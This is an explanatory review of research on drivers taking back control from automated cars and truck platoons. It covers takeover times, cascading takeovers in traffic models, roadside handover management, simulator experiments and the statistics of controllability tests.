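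But some of these takeovers were necessary. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 43% the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In a larger set of 2,031 takeovers during which the gap was closing, the danger usually increased after the driver took control. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. A controller designed to discourage takeovers would have to avoid discouraging the ones that prevent a crash.

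### How takeovers could cascade

If the car behind slows because of a takeover, its driver may also switch to manual driving. Li, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic*, model this with cars that can switch between automated and manual modes, mixed with cars that are always manual. The chance of switching depends on the mode of the car ahead. The model has four switching rates, each expressed as a probability per second:

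| Switch | Car ahead is manual | Car ahead is automated |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to automated | λ₁ | λ₃ |
| Automated to manual | λ₂ | λ₄ |

If q is the fraction of all cars that are in manual mode, the average rate of switching from automated to manual is

qλ₂ + (1 − q)λ₄.

When λ₂ is larger than λ₄, each takeover raises q and makes further takeovers more likely.

Once a switch between modes begins, the car stays in its current mode for a lockout period, set at 3 seconds, while the system checks that the driver is ready or that conditions are suitable for automation. An emergency takeover can skip the lockout. The model is "semi-Markov" because the probability of a change depends on how long the car has been waiting as well as on its current mode, whereas in an ordinary Markov model it depends only on the current mode.

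Takeovers reduce road capacity because human drivers leave longer gaps. Li and colleagues assume a time gap of 1.0 seconds plus 5 metres for automated cars, and 1.5 seconds plus 7 metres for manual ones. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), each lane carries 2,400 cars an hour if all are automated (one every 1.5 seconds) and about 1,640 if all are manual (one every 2.2 seconds).

In a hypothetical example of this feedback, 20 of 100 cars are always manual and the other 80 start in automated mode. Drivers of the 80 cars begin to take over after an average of 20 seconds behind a manual car (λ₂ = 0.05) or 100 seconds behind an automated one (λ₄ = 0.01). After a takeover, they wait an average of 50 seconds before starting to switch back, whether the car ahead is manual or automated (λ₁ = λ₃ = 0.02).

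At the start q is 0.2, so the takeover rate is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.018 per second. If that rate held, each car would alternate between about 59 seconds of automated driving and 53 seconds of manual driving, including the lockouts, and about 38 of the 80 cars would be manual at any moment. But every takeover puts another manual car in front of someone, so the rate rises to about 0.039 per second, the average automated spell shrinks to 29 seconds, and the traffic settles with about 52 of the 80 cars in manual mode.

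| | Manual cars out of 100 | Average time between cars | Cars per hour per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 1.64 s | 2,200 |
| Takeovers without feedback | 58 | 1.91 s | 1,890 |
| Takeovers with feedback | 72 | 2.00 s | 1,800 |

The feedback costs about 90 cars an hour, on top of the 310 lost to takeovers that would have happened anyway.

Using speeds recorded on real roads, Li and colleagues found a difference of up to about 100 cars an hour per lane between sets of switching rates. Automated driving can also spread in free-flowing traffic, where drivers behind automated cars may be more willing to switch automation on. But the gain is smaller, because cars that are always manual limit how much capacity can improve.

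The model's weak point is its switching rates, which Li and colleagues chose for comparison and did not measure. In their congested scenario, drivers begin to take over at an average rate of 0.5 per second, or after about two seconds of automated driving. Zhong and colleagues cite an estimate from real driving of one voluntary takeover every four miles, which at 36 km/h is one every 11 minutes. At that rate, if drivers switched back as quickly as in the example above, only about 8% of the switchable cars would be manual at any moment, leaving few manual cars to contribute to a cascade. Takeovers may well be more frequent in heavy traffic, but they would have to be far more frequent for the modelled losses to occur.

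The model also does not include vehicles' positions. It assumes that the car ahead of any driver is manual with probability q, so a takeover affects a car a kilometre away as much as the one directly behind. It can estimate lost capacity across a large stream of traffic, but not how takeovers would spread along a particular platoon.

### When many vehicles hand over in the same place

Takeovers can also cluster because many vehicles reach the same obstacle. If roadworks leave a bus lane as the only way past, human drivers can work this out, but automated vehicles may be unable to determine whether they are allowed to use it. They then request takeovers at nearly the same point, where their drivers also need to change lanes. If a car passes every two seconds and each driver needs ten seconds to steer steadily again, about five consecutive drivers would be recovering at once.

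The EU-funded project TransAID developed ways for roadside equipment to manage places where automated vehicles hand control to their drivers. *Management of Transitions of Control in Mixed Traffic with Automated Vehicles*, by Correa, Maerivoet and colleagues, describes three. The equipment can prevent takeovers, for example by sending vehicles a route around roadworks. It can spread them out by asking vehicles to hand over at different times and places. If neither is possible, it can manage the handover, for example by directing a vehicle to a safe place to stop if its driver does not respond.

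Alms, Flötteröd and colleagues simulated a 1.8-kilometre, two-lane city road leading to a zone where automated driving was not possible in *Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Vehicles on Urban Corridors*. Every five minutes they added a vehicle whose driver failed to respond. Without traffic management, the handovers at the entrance to the zone caused a jam. Spreading out the takeover requests mostly eliminated the jam but did not reduce the number of near-collisions, defined as a time to collision below three seconds. Near-collisions fell considerably only when the traffic management also directed vehicles with unresponsive drivers to free parking spaces, so that they no longer stopped in the lane.

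Other TransAID simulations showed more benefit from spreading out takeover requests alone. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues, 2021) cites results in which this raised throughput by 20% and cut the probability of a time to collision below three seconds by 88%. The regular failed takeovers in the study by Alms and colleagues may explain much of the difference, since spreading out requests does not help a driver who never responds.

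Coll-Perales and colleagues also tested the system on an airport runway, in 50 tests with one automated car travelling at 60 km/h. They assumed the driver never responded, so the car always had to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. In one arrangement, the car issued its takeover request at a fixed point 500 metres before the closed zone. It waited ten seconds, slowed to 20 km/h and searched for a parking space with its own sensors. In the other, the roadside unit sent the car instructions on where to issue the request and which space to use.

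| Arrangement | Car reached a safe space |
|---|---|
| Fixed point, no further search | 12.5% |
| Fixed point, search for up to 50 m | 50% |
| Fixed point, search up to the closed zone | 62.5% |
| Individual request and assigned space | 100% |

In the remaining tests, the car stopped in the traffic lane. Letting it search longer helped it find a space, but when it found none, it stopped only about 2 metres before the closed zone, where it would be more likely to block the traffic behind.

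The trial showed that the messages and the manoeuvre worked on a real car. But there was always at least one free space, and the researchers gave the roadside unit the location of that space. Most of the improvement probably came from that information. Only one car was on the runway, so the trial could not test whether spreading out takeover requests helps neighbouring drivers.

Takeovers can slow traffic even when every driver responds in time. Alms and Wagner (2026) explain that an automated car may slow down to open a larger gap before handing over control. In dense traffic, frequent handovers can therefore cause slowdowns that spread back along the road.

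### Steering traffic through one automated car

Control theorists have also studied the reverse, whether a single automated car can smooth the human-driven traffic around it. They usually model a ring road, where every car follows another and a disturbance can travel all the way round. They ask whether this traffic is *controllable* in the mathematical sense, not the vehicle-safety sense, when the only input is the automated car's acceleration.

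*Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proves that such a ring has exactly one feature the automated car cannot control, the sum of the gaps between vehicles, which is fixed by the ring's length. This feature is stable, so it does no harm. In *Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) extend the analysis to human drivers who behave differently from one another. The ring is still not completely controllable, but under a mild condition the automated car can stabilise it, meaning it can return traffic to a steady flow after a small disturbance. They also derive an upper limit on the traffic speed the automated car can achieve.

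The proofs apply only to small disturbances, because they replace real driving behaviour with a linear approximation that holds near steady flow. *Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) finds that some disturbances in speed can still destabilise a ring of traffic controlled by one automated car. The automated car also has less influence on an ordinary road than on a ring, because drivers respond mainly to the vehicle ahead and the car's actions affect only the traffic behind it.

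If the driver of that car takes over, the ring loses its only controlled input. A voluntary takeover can therefore both create a disturbance and remove the automated control that could have absorbed it.

However, many automated cars now on the road do not smooth traffic flow. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) finds that at 20 and 30 metres per second, current automated cars without V2V communication amplified changes in speed more often than human drivers did. Taking over from one of these cars may therefore disrupt the traffic behind less than the theory suggests.

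### What the models leave out

None of these models represents the whole sequence from one driver's takeover to the next. The shared-control model includes gaps and braking, but its drivers never decide whether to take over. Zhong and colleagues model that decision in one car, but the five drivers behind it are already driving manually. The cascade model lets any driver switch, but it omits collisions and the gaps between individual vehicles. The models therefore cannot give the probability that a takeover in a real platoon would cause a second takeover or a crash.

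The models also simplify the drivers. Wang and colleagues give every driver the same preferences, and Zhong and colleagues excluded takeovers followed by a lane change, although changing lanes is a natural response to a car that follows too closely. The simulator participants also had a financial incentive to arrive on time.

Measuring how takeovers spread would require recordings from several consecutive vehicles, showing when each was in automated mode and when its driver braked. Wang and Zhou's dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, but each recording comes from a single car with a forward-facing camera, so it cannot show whether the driver behind also took over.

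## Experiments on taking over a single automated vehicle

Estimates of whether a driver can take over in time come mostly from experiments with a single automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to resume control, how much warning they get and how well they then drive.

### A takeover experiment step by step

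In *Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation*, Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues looked for the shortest warning that drivers need from a Level 3 system designed for traffic jams. Their simulator is a full-size Toyota Camry inside a dome, on a motion system that imitates braking and cornering. The simulated car drove itself along a congested motorway at 22 mph (35 km/h) while the driver sorted emails on a phone. Part of the drivers' pay depended on how well they sorted the emails, which gave them a reason to stop watching the road.

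At the end of each traffic jam, a stopped vehicle or roadworks appeared in the driver's lane. The car issued a takeover request with a sound and a visual message, followed by a more urgent alert. The driver had to take over and steer around the obstacle. If the driver did nothing before time ran out, the car began to brake by itself.

The researchers recorded when the driver first braked or turned the wheel by at least ten degrees. A driver succeeded by starting to respond at least 4.6 seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle. The researchers set this threshold using the responses of a separate group who had watched the road throughout. The next warning time was shorter after a success and longer after a failure, up to a maximum of 7.5 seconds.

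Each of the 40 drivers in the main experiment went through 12 takeovers. Most drivers ended with a warning of 4 to 5 seconds, but about 15% still needed more than 6.5 seconds. Drivers who were looking at the road usually succeeded even with the shortest warnings. Those looking down at the phone succeeded only about half the time, although this rose to 82% when they had 7 to 7.5 seconds.

These results probably overstate how well drivers would take over on real roads. Participants had twelve takeovers in about 35 minutes, so they learned to expect the next one, whereas a real driver might go for weeks without an urgent request. The length of each warning also depended on the driver's earlier performance, so the success rates for short and long warnings come from different mixes of drivers.

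Many experiments also measure the quality of the takeover, for example how close the car came to a collision, how harshly the driver braked or how far the car strayed from its lane. Some also record the driver's heart rate or use a questionnaire. Liang and colleagues found 38 such measures and no agreed standard. The choice of measure can change how a takeover is rated, because a driver who brakes abruptly may stay further from the obstacle and so score well on safety. In a platoon, the same braking would endanger the vehicle behind.

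### From the request to steady driving

During a takeover, the driver has to notice the request, put hands and feet back on the controls, understand the scene, choose what to do, and then steady the vehicle. These stages overlap, and drivers do not go through all of them at the same pace.

Drivers usually notice a takeover request quickly. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists an earlier experiment in which drivers reading a magazine looked back at the road within about 1.4 seconds. They put their hands on the wheel between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds after the request, but no collision was imminent. In another listed experiment, stationary cars blocked the road seven seconds ahead, and drivers had their hands on the wheel or their foot on the brake in less than two seconds.

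A driver's understanding of the scene is harder to observe, because a driver can hold the wheel and look ahead without knowing whether the next lane is free. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed, an input generally counts as deliberate once the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Just touching the wheel may be a reflex. Even a deliberate input can come before the driver understands the situation, and the review cites evidence of poor awareness among drivers who had seven seconds' warning.

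### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Each average was for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of this range comes from differences in urgency. The longest average is from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown before handing over. In another experiment, drivers who had to brake as soon as they saw a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

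To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment. The table gives some of the average differences.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget rather than a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s |
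| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request rather than a visual one alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests rest on five or fewer experiments each. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so takeover time partly reflects how rushed they feel. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second time budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget, but did not rise further with a 15-second budget.

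The average response time is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers because the distribution is right-skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a few taking far longer. One group of older drivers who were reading when the request came averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times were log-normally distributed, as skewed data often are, half would respond within 4.0 seconds, about 8% would take more than 7 seconds, and about 1% would take more than 10.

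Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times vary much more in conditions where the average is long. A distracting task can therefore delay the slowest drivers considerably more than the average driver. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that collisions are outliers in the distribution, so the slowest drivers matter most for safety.

Takeover times vary even more when drivers have no reason to hurry. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over a simulated car while either monitoring it or reading a newspaper. Reading made their responses slower and more varied. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter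 time and 800 metres in the longer one.

Claims Journal (2017) reports that the requests in this experiment came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so response times varied widely even though drivers had good reason to expect another request soon. Some of the slowest drivers would surely have responded faster to a braking lorry, so 25.7 seconds is not the time a driver needs in an emergency. But a planned handover, such as one before a motorway exit, has to allow for drivers who finish reading a paragraph before they take over. Eriksson warned in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that seven seconds, a figure from studies of emergencies, could be too short for such routine handovers.

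### Test drivers on public roads

Takeover times recorded on real roads are much shorter. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) examined takeovers during tests of automated cars in California between 2014 and 2017. Liang and colleagues put the number of cases at 1,143, from four manufacturers whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, so most of the cases must have come from manufacturers near the fast end of that range.

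Liang and colleagues treat the gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds as a warning that simulator results may not apply to real cars. The difference between simulators and real cars may explain part of the gap. In one earlier comparison, drivers with no distracting task took 4.56 seconds to complete the takeover in a simulator and 3.08 seconds in a real car. However, Zhang and colleagues found that simulator realism had no significant effect on average takeover times, although only five of their 129 experiments used real cars.

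The difference in drivers probably matters more. Companies employ test drivers to watch an unfinished system and catch its mistakes. These drivers look at the road, know that the automation may stop at any moment and have practised taking over. The California figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how a professional supervising a trial might respond, but they are poor evidence of how a commuter would respond while answering emails.

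### Steering after the first response

A driver can respond in time and still crash. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated car travelling at 110 km/h requested a takeover five seconds before it would reach two crashed vehicles on a bend. Of the 30 drivers, 29 took over within the five seconds, but four hit the crashed vehicles.

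Each driver could take over in only one way, and the researchers assigned ten drivers to each method.

| Method of taking over | Average time | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal | 1.04 s | 0 of 10 |
| Turning the steering wheel | 2.00 s | 1 of 10 |
| Pressing a button | 2.49 s | 3 of 10 |

Pressing the brake both switches off the automation and slows the car, whereas a driver who switches it off with a button still has to brake or steer. This probably explains part of the difference in crashes, though the groups were small. The drivers were aged between 23 and 38 and had no distracting task, so a more varied group might have done worse.

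Drivers may not notice how badly a takeover has gone. In a simulator experiment, Favaro and colleagues told 40 drivers to monitor the road, then switched off the automation on an S-shaped bend with no visible hazard. The car left its lane unintentionally in 69% of cases, yet all but one driver described the takeover as successful. The largest drift from the centre of the lane averaged about 0.9 metres at 55 mph (89 km/h) and 2.0 metres at 65 mph (105 km/h).

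Most of the drivers (78%) first steered and accelerated rather than braking, and nearly a third of those later remembered braking. A little extra speed may be harmless on an empty road, but a platoon driver who accelerates instead of braking closes the gap to the truck ahead.

Drivers seem to need several seconds to steady their steering after taking over. In another simulator experiment, 27 drivers regained control 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a bend where roadworks closed one lane. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h), and the drivers had no other task. Of the nine drivers with 2 seconds, one left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. All 18 drivers with 5 or 8 seconds got through.

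The drivers' steering in the bend followed the same pattern. The standard deviation of the steering wheel angle averaged 37 degrees in the 2-second group, 14 degrees in the 5-second group and 8 degrees in the 8-second group. The last two groups did not differ significantly, so most of the disturbance may pass within about five seconds when the driver is already watching the road. But with nine drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect that lasted longer.

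### How much warning is enough

A time budget has to leave room for steadying the vehicle as well as for the first response. Liang and colleagues express this as

time budget = takeover time + buffer.

They subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended time budget in each of ten experiments. The remaining buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, so on average about two-thirds of the recommended budget comes after the driver's first input.

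The recommended time budgets in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, and 7 seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers. These recommendations depend heavily on which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments in the review's table of time budgets, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not that it is long enough.

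Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget increases. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve until drivers have enough time to understand the scene and act calmly. With more time than that, outcomes slowly get worse, because the takeover becomes inefficient and an early request may look like a false alarm. In the roadworks experiment, some drivers given 8 seconds said they had been confused because they could not yet see why the car had handed over.

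The rising side of the curve is well supported, but the falling side is more speculative. Liang and colleagues propose it as a hypothesis for new experiments to test, and they judge outcomes by comfort as well as safety. One study they cite tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable, while in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review gives little reason to think that a long warning causes crashes, provided drivers still believe it.

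Because drivers differ so much, Liang and colleagues recommend that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. The car could base this prediction on gaze-tracking cameras, sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, and traffic information. In one experiment, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions within the researchers' limit.

This would help with a driver who is visibly looking at a phone, but the car also has to detect the hazard early enough. At 120 km/h, giving the driver 7 seconds to take over means detecting the hazard from 233 metres away, which may require an early radio warning.

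### What a controllability test proves

Safety engineers also use driver experiments to decide how much they can rely on people when a system fails. To rate a failure as C2, or normally controllable, they commonly expose 20 ordinary drivers to it and require all 20 to control it. The test comes from a European code of practice for driver assistance, which preceded the *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) from the research project L3Pilot.

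Suppose the true success rate among all drivers is p. If the test drivers are a random sample and do not affect one another, the chance that all 20 succeed is p²⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.861. A system with a true success rate below 86% would therefore pass less than one time in 20. In this sense, a pass shows a success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence.

This is slightly short of the 90% in the definition of C2. To show a rate of at least p with 95% confidence, the number of drivers who must all succeed is

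n = log(0.05) / log(p),

rounded up. For 90% that means 29 drivers, and for 99%, the threshold for C1, it means 299. If one of the 20 drivers fails, the test supports a rate of only 78%. Karimi and colleagues' ten pedal users, none of whom crashed, support a rate of at least 74%.

A good system can also fail the test by chance. If 95% of drivers can control a failure, all 20 drivers in a test group will succeed only 36% of the time. A developer might then repeat the test until a group passes, but this weakens the result. If only 86% of drivers can control the failure, the system still has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

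The success rate for a string of vehicles can be low even when each driver's success rate is high. If ten drivers must all respond correctly, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance that all ten succeed is p¹⁰.

| True success rate per driver | Test drivers who must all succeed to show it | Chance that ten drivers in a string all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20 | 22% |
| 90% | 29 | 35% |
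| 99% | 299 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 99% |

If each of the ten drivers in the string had a 90% success rate, at least one would fail in about two out of three events. For all ten to succeed in 99% of events, each driver would need a success rate of 99.9%. Confirming that rate would take a simulator experiment with 2,995 people, which is unlikely to be practical.

Driver failures in a real string of vehicles would not be independent. Fog or a confusing alert could make several drivers fail in the same event, which, for the same failure rate per driver, would leave more events in which nobody fails. Ten drivers who each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed in 90% of events if their failures always coincided, but in none if no two failures ever coincided, because one driver would then fail in every event. If each driver succeeded 99% of the time, all ten would succeed in 90% to 99% of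 events, a narrower range.

These limits assume that each driver is as likely to succeed in the string as alone. This may be too optimistic, because one driver's hard braking can leave the next driver with less time than any driver had in the single-car test.

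## Experiments on taking over inside a platoon

In most single-car experiments, the driver had to avoid something further down the road. In a platoon, the driver's nearest hazard is the vehicle ahead, which also blocks the view of the road. Researchers have studied platoon driving in simulators since the 1990s, mostly with planned handovers and uneventful drives. They have only occasionally made the leader brake or the automation fail while the gap was short.

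### Failures on the automated highway

In the 1990s, the US government studied automated highways, on which cars would drive themselves in a dedicated lane. The Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Aspects of the Transfer of Control* (1995) reports two simulator experiments in which younger and older drivers took back control from such a system. Willemsen, Stuiver and Hogema point out in *Transition of Control* that there were many collisions and drivers often strayed out of their lane as they moved from the automated lane to a manual one. The agency's *The Driver's Response to an Automated Highway System with Reduced Capability* (1996) reports an experiment in which drivers took over the steering on a gentle curve, and some also took over speed control. The drivers made larger steering movements than the automation had.

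In an experiment published in 1999, twenty people drove a simulated car manually and also rode in an automated one, both as the leader of a platoon and as a follower at headways of 1 second and 0.25 seconds. In an emergency test, the automation failed and the gap became uncomfortably short unless the driver took over speed control, which only half of the drivers did.

With 20 drivers, this result is compatible with a true success rate of about 27% to 73%. Even the top of that range is well below the 90% that safety engineers require to call a failure normally controllable. The drivers were also less alert and made less mental effort when the car drove itself. The researchers saw the result as a sign of complacency, which is also a concern with airline pilots. They concluded that if an automated system might fail and the driver is the backup, the driver should have an active role and the failure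 should be obvious.

Farber commented on the experiment in the same issue of the journal, according to the research index SafetyLit. *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'* (1999), by de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, discusses the benefits of introducing automation gradually, the use of a simulator, and whether drivers can reclaim control when the automation has not detected the problem.

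If the automation does not detect a problem, it cannot issue a takeover request, so the driver has to notice the shrinking gap unaided. The experiment therefore tested the drivers' monitoring as well as their ability to take over. A clear alarm might have led more drivers to act, but faults in a real platoon could also fail to trigger an alarm.

### Opening the gap before handing back control

Even drivers who are waiting for a signal to brake have trouble at platoon distances. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Taking Back the Wheel* (2021), describes tests from Energy ITS, a Japanese project on truck platoons. Participants followed 10 metres (0.45 seconds) behind a truck at 80 km/h and braked as soon as its brake lights came on. They responded in about 0.6 seconds on average, and could avoid a collision only by braking harder than the truck ahead. If the lead truck brakes at 6 metres per second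 squared, a driver with that response time has to brake at about 6.5. A driver who was not expecting the signal would take longer to respond and have to brake even harder.

At the Dutch research institute TNO, Willemsen and colleagues designed a system on the assumption that the driver could not be the backup. Their "virtual tow bar" steers a car and controls its speed so that it follows closely behind another vehicle. They tested it at 100 km/h with headways of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 seconds, which are gaps of about 3, 8 and 22 metres. When the driver wants to leave, the system opens the gap before it hands back control:

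1. The driver presses a button or touches the brake pedal.
2. The system keeps control of the car and increases the gap over 10 or 15 seconds.
3. In some versions, it then counts down for five seconds so that the driver can prepare.
4. A sound tells the driver to take over, and the system hands back the steering and speed control together.

The procedure takes 10 to 20 seconds, in which the car travels roughly 280 to 560 metres. This is acceptable before a motorway exit but much too slow in an emergency. The automation also has to keep working until the gap is open, so the car still needs an automatic backup in case the automation fails. To increase its headway from 0.3 seconds to 1 second in ten seconds, the car has to travel about 2 metres per second slower than its leader on average, which in a longer platoon would also slow the vehicles behind.

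Sixteen people tried the system in TNO's moving simulator. At the end of their last run, the vehicle ahead braked shortly after they took over. They seemed to respond more slowly than in a manual run at the start of the experiment, even though their following distances were similar. They also turned the steering wheel further in the first three seconds after taking over than when driving manually through the same place. One driver lost control of the car at the handover.

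Willemsen and colleagues caution that 16 people are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Every participant did the manual braking test first and the automated one last, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. But if people do respond more slowly just after a handover, opening the gap beforehand gives them room to react. The researchers also suggest making automatic emergency braking more sensitive for a short time after the handover, though this would cause some false alarms.

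### Truck drivers leaving a platoon

In a later TNO experiment, 22 professional truck drivers took over without the system first widening the gap to the truck ahead. They followed that truck at 80 km/h with a headway of 0.8 seconds, or about 18 metres. Each driver completed one run while watching the road, one while using a hand-held tablet and one with closed eyes. After four to eight minutes the truck issued a takeover request, and the drivers pressed a button to take control when they felt ready.

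Zhang used video recordings to split the response into two parts. The first lasted until the driver's hands started to move towards the wheel, and the second until the driver pressed the button.

| Activity before the request | Until the hands moved | From then until the button press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.78 s | 1.67 s | 2.45 s |
| Using a hand-held tablet | 0.91 s | 4.61 s | 5.53 s |
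| Eyes closed | 1.89 s | 3.53 s | 5.42 s |

Drivers with a tablet noticed the request almost as quickly as those watching the road, but they had to put the tablet down, and two also had to put on or take off their glasses. Six of the drivers with closed eyes had leaned back and needed to adjust their seats. Another seemed to have fallen asleep and looked confused for the first few seconds. Drivers pressed the button within 8.5 seconds in 95% of the trials, but the slowest took 11.3 seconds.

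In a repeat experiment with 22 other truck drivers, the researchers mounted the tablet on the centre console. These drivers took control an average of 2.8 seconds sooner than those who had held a tablet in their hands. Mounting the tablet is a cheap way to speed up planned handovers, but the drivers were still far too slow for an emergency at a gap of 10 metres.

The takeover requests in the first experiment were not urgent and did not mean that anything was wrong. To see whether the drivers were ready to drive, the researchers added two runs in which the lead truck braked three seconds after the driver took over. The drivers braked after 1.07 seconds on average, and none crashed. But the lead truck braked at 5 metres per second squared for only two seconds, which slowed it from 80 to 44 km/h. If it had braked to a standstill, a driver still 18 metres behind who responded in the average time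 would have had to brake harder than the lead truck to avoid hitting it.

In the repeat experiment, the lead truck braked as soon as the driver pressed the button. One driver who had been resting with closed eyes responded too late and hit the lead truck. A driver who presses the button to signal readiness may therefore still not be ready for what happens next.

Drivers in both experiments generally steadied their steering and speed within 10 to 20 seconds but took much longer to open a comfortable gap. In the first experiment, the headway grew for about a minute and a half before levelling off at around 2.7 seconds, or 60 metres. In the repeat experiment, most drivers were still following the lead truck more closely two minutes after taking over than when they had driven manually throughout. These results strongly support letting the automation open the gap, which it can do in 10 or 15 seconds,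 before the driver has to respond to anything.

### Comparing truck and car drivers

Zhang found no statistically significant overall difference between the first group of truck drivers and 18 car drivers who had done the same tasks in the same simulator, fitted with a car cabin. The car drivers travelled at 100 km/h, also with a headway of 0.8 seconds. They needed 2.66 seconds to take over when watching the road, 4.43 seconds when using the tablet and 4.26 seconds when their eyes were closed.

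The groups differed more in what they did afterwards. Car drivers pressed the accelerator within about one and a half seconds on average. Truck drivers waited five to eight seconds, so their trucks slowed down and the gap grew. When the vehicle ahead braked, the truck drivers responded sooner. Those who had been using a tablet braked after 1.03 seconds on average, compared with 1.86 seconds for the car drivers. They also braked less hard.

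Training and experience may explain some of this, but the truck drivers were also older, drove more slowly and had a different cabin. Coasting after a takeover is sensible in a two-truck platoon because it quickly makes the situation safer, but in a longer platoon it would force the truck behind to slow down too.

The short gaps in a platoon may also affect how people drive after they leave it. In a simulator experiment on car platoons by Skottke, Huestegge and colleagues (2014), drivers kept shorter headways than usual for about 10 kilometres, or roughly six minutes, after leaving. Following too closely gives a driver less time to respond to a hazard. However, a study of truck drivers on real motorways found no significant change in headway.

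### Seeing past the truck ahead

A driver might take over more easily after seeing the problem develop. Zhang tested this with the first group of 22 truck drivers in a final run at a headway of 0.3 seconds, or about 7 metres. Twelve of them saw a simulated screen on the back of the lead truck showing the road in front of it, and the other ten saw an ordinary trailer. The researchers told all the drivers to pay attention.

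After about five minutes, the truck sounded a warning and returned control to the driver. The lead truck then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary vehicle 200 metres from where the warning had begun. All 22 drivers avoided a collision by braking or changing lanes.

Drivers watched the road for 73% of the time with the screen and 62% without it, compared with 85% when driving manually. The screen made no statistically significant difference to how soon they first braked or steered, which took an average of 2.89 seconds with it and 2.70 seconds without it. Drivers who had the screen braked more gently, with a maximum deceleration of 5.3 metres per second squared instead of 6.1. The thesis also reports that they made smaller steering movements, but the averages are too close, and the individual results too scattered, to support a significant difference.

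This experiment shows that attentive drivers can deal with an obstacle well ahead of a platoon, but not that they can take over safely at a gap of 7 metres, because the lead truck moved out of their way. If it had braked hard in the lane, they would have needed to respond within a few tenths of a second. Drivers also probably had more time than the thesis suggests. It gives 6.5 seconds to a collision, but a truck at 80 km/h needs 9 seconds to cover 200 metres. The longer time also fits the results better, since drivers who stayed in their lane had an average minimum time to collision of about four seconds.

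In a real platoon, the lead truck could send its camera feed by V2V to a screen in the following cab. *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that streamed live video from the vehicle ahead to help drivers overtake. It also cites an experiment in which a live view from the lead truck made drivers calmer at short gaps, judging by their breathing and skin conductance. Calmer drivers may not take over any faster, and might even watch the automation less carefully.

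### Warning drivers before they have to take over

V2V could also give the driver an early warning instead of a picture. At 80 km/h, a message from 300 metres away allows the driver 7.9 seconds. That would be enough for the average driver in Zhang's experiments, even one holding a tablet or with closed eyes, but not for the slowest drivers, who took 11 to 13 seconds.

The warning need not always lead to a takeover. Zhang and colleagues developed a "monitoring request", which asks the driver to watch the road because a takeover request may follow. Their version used the car's position to warn the driver before places such as roadworks, but a V2V message could also trigger it. Physical preparation may help too. In an earlier car experiment that the thesis describes, drivers who monitored the road with their hands on the wheel took over faster than those who only watched, and fewer of them failed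 to intervene.

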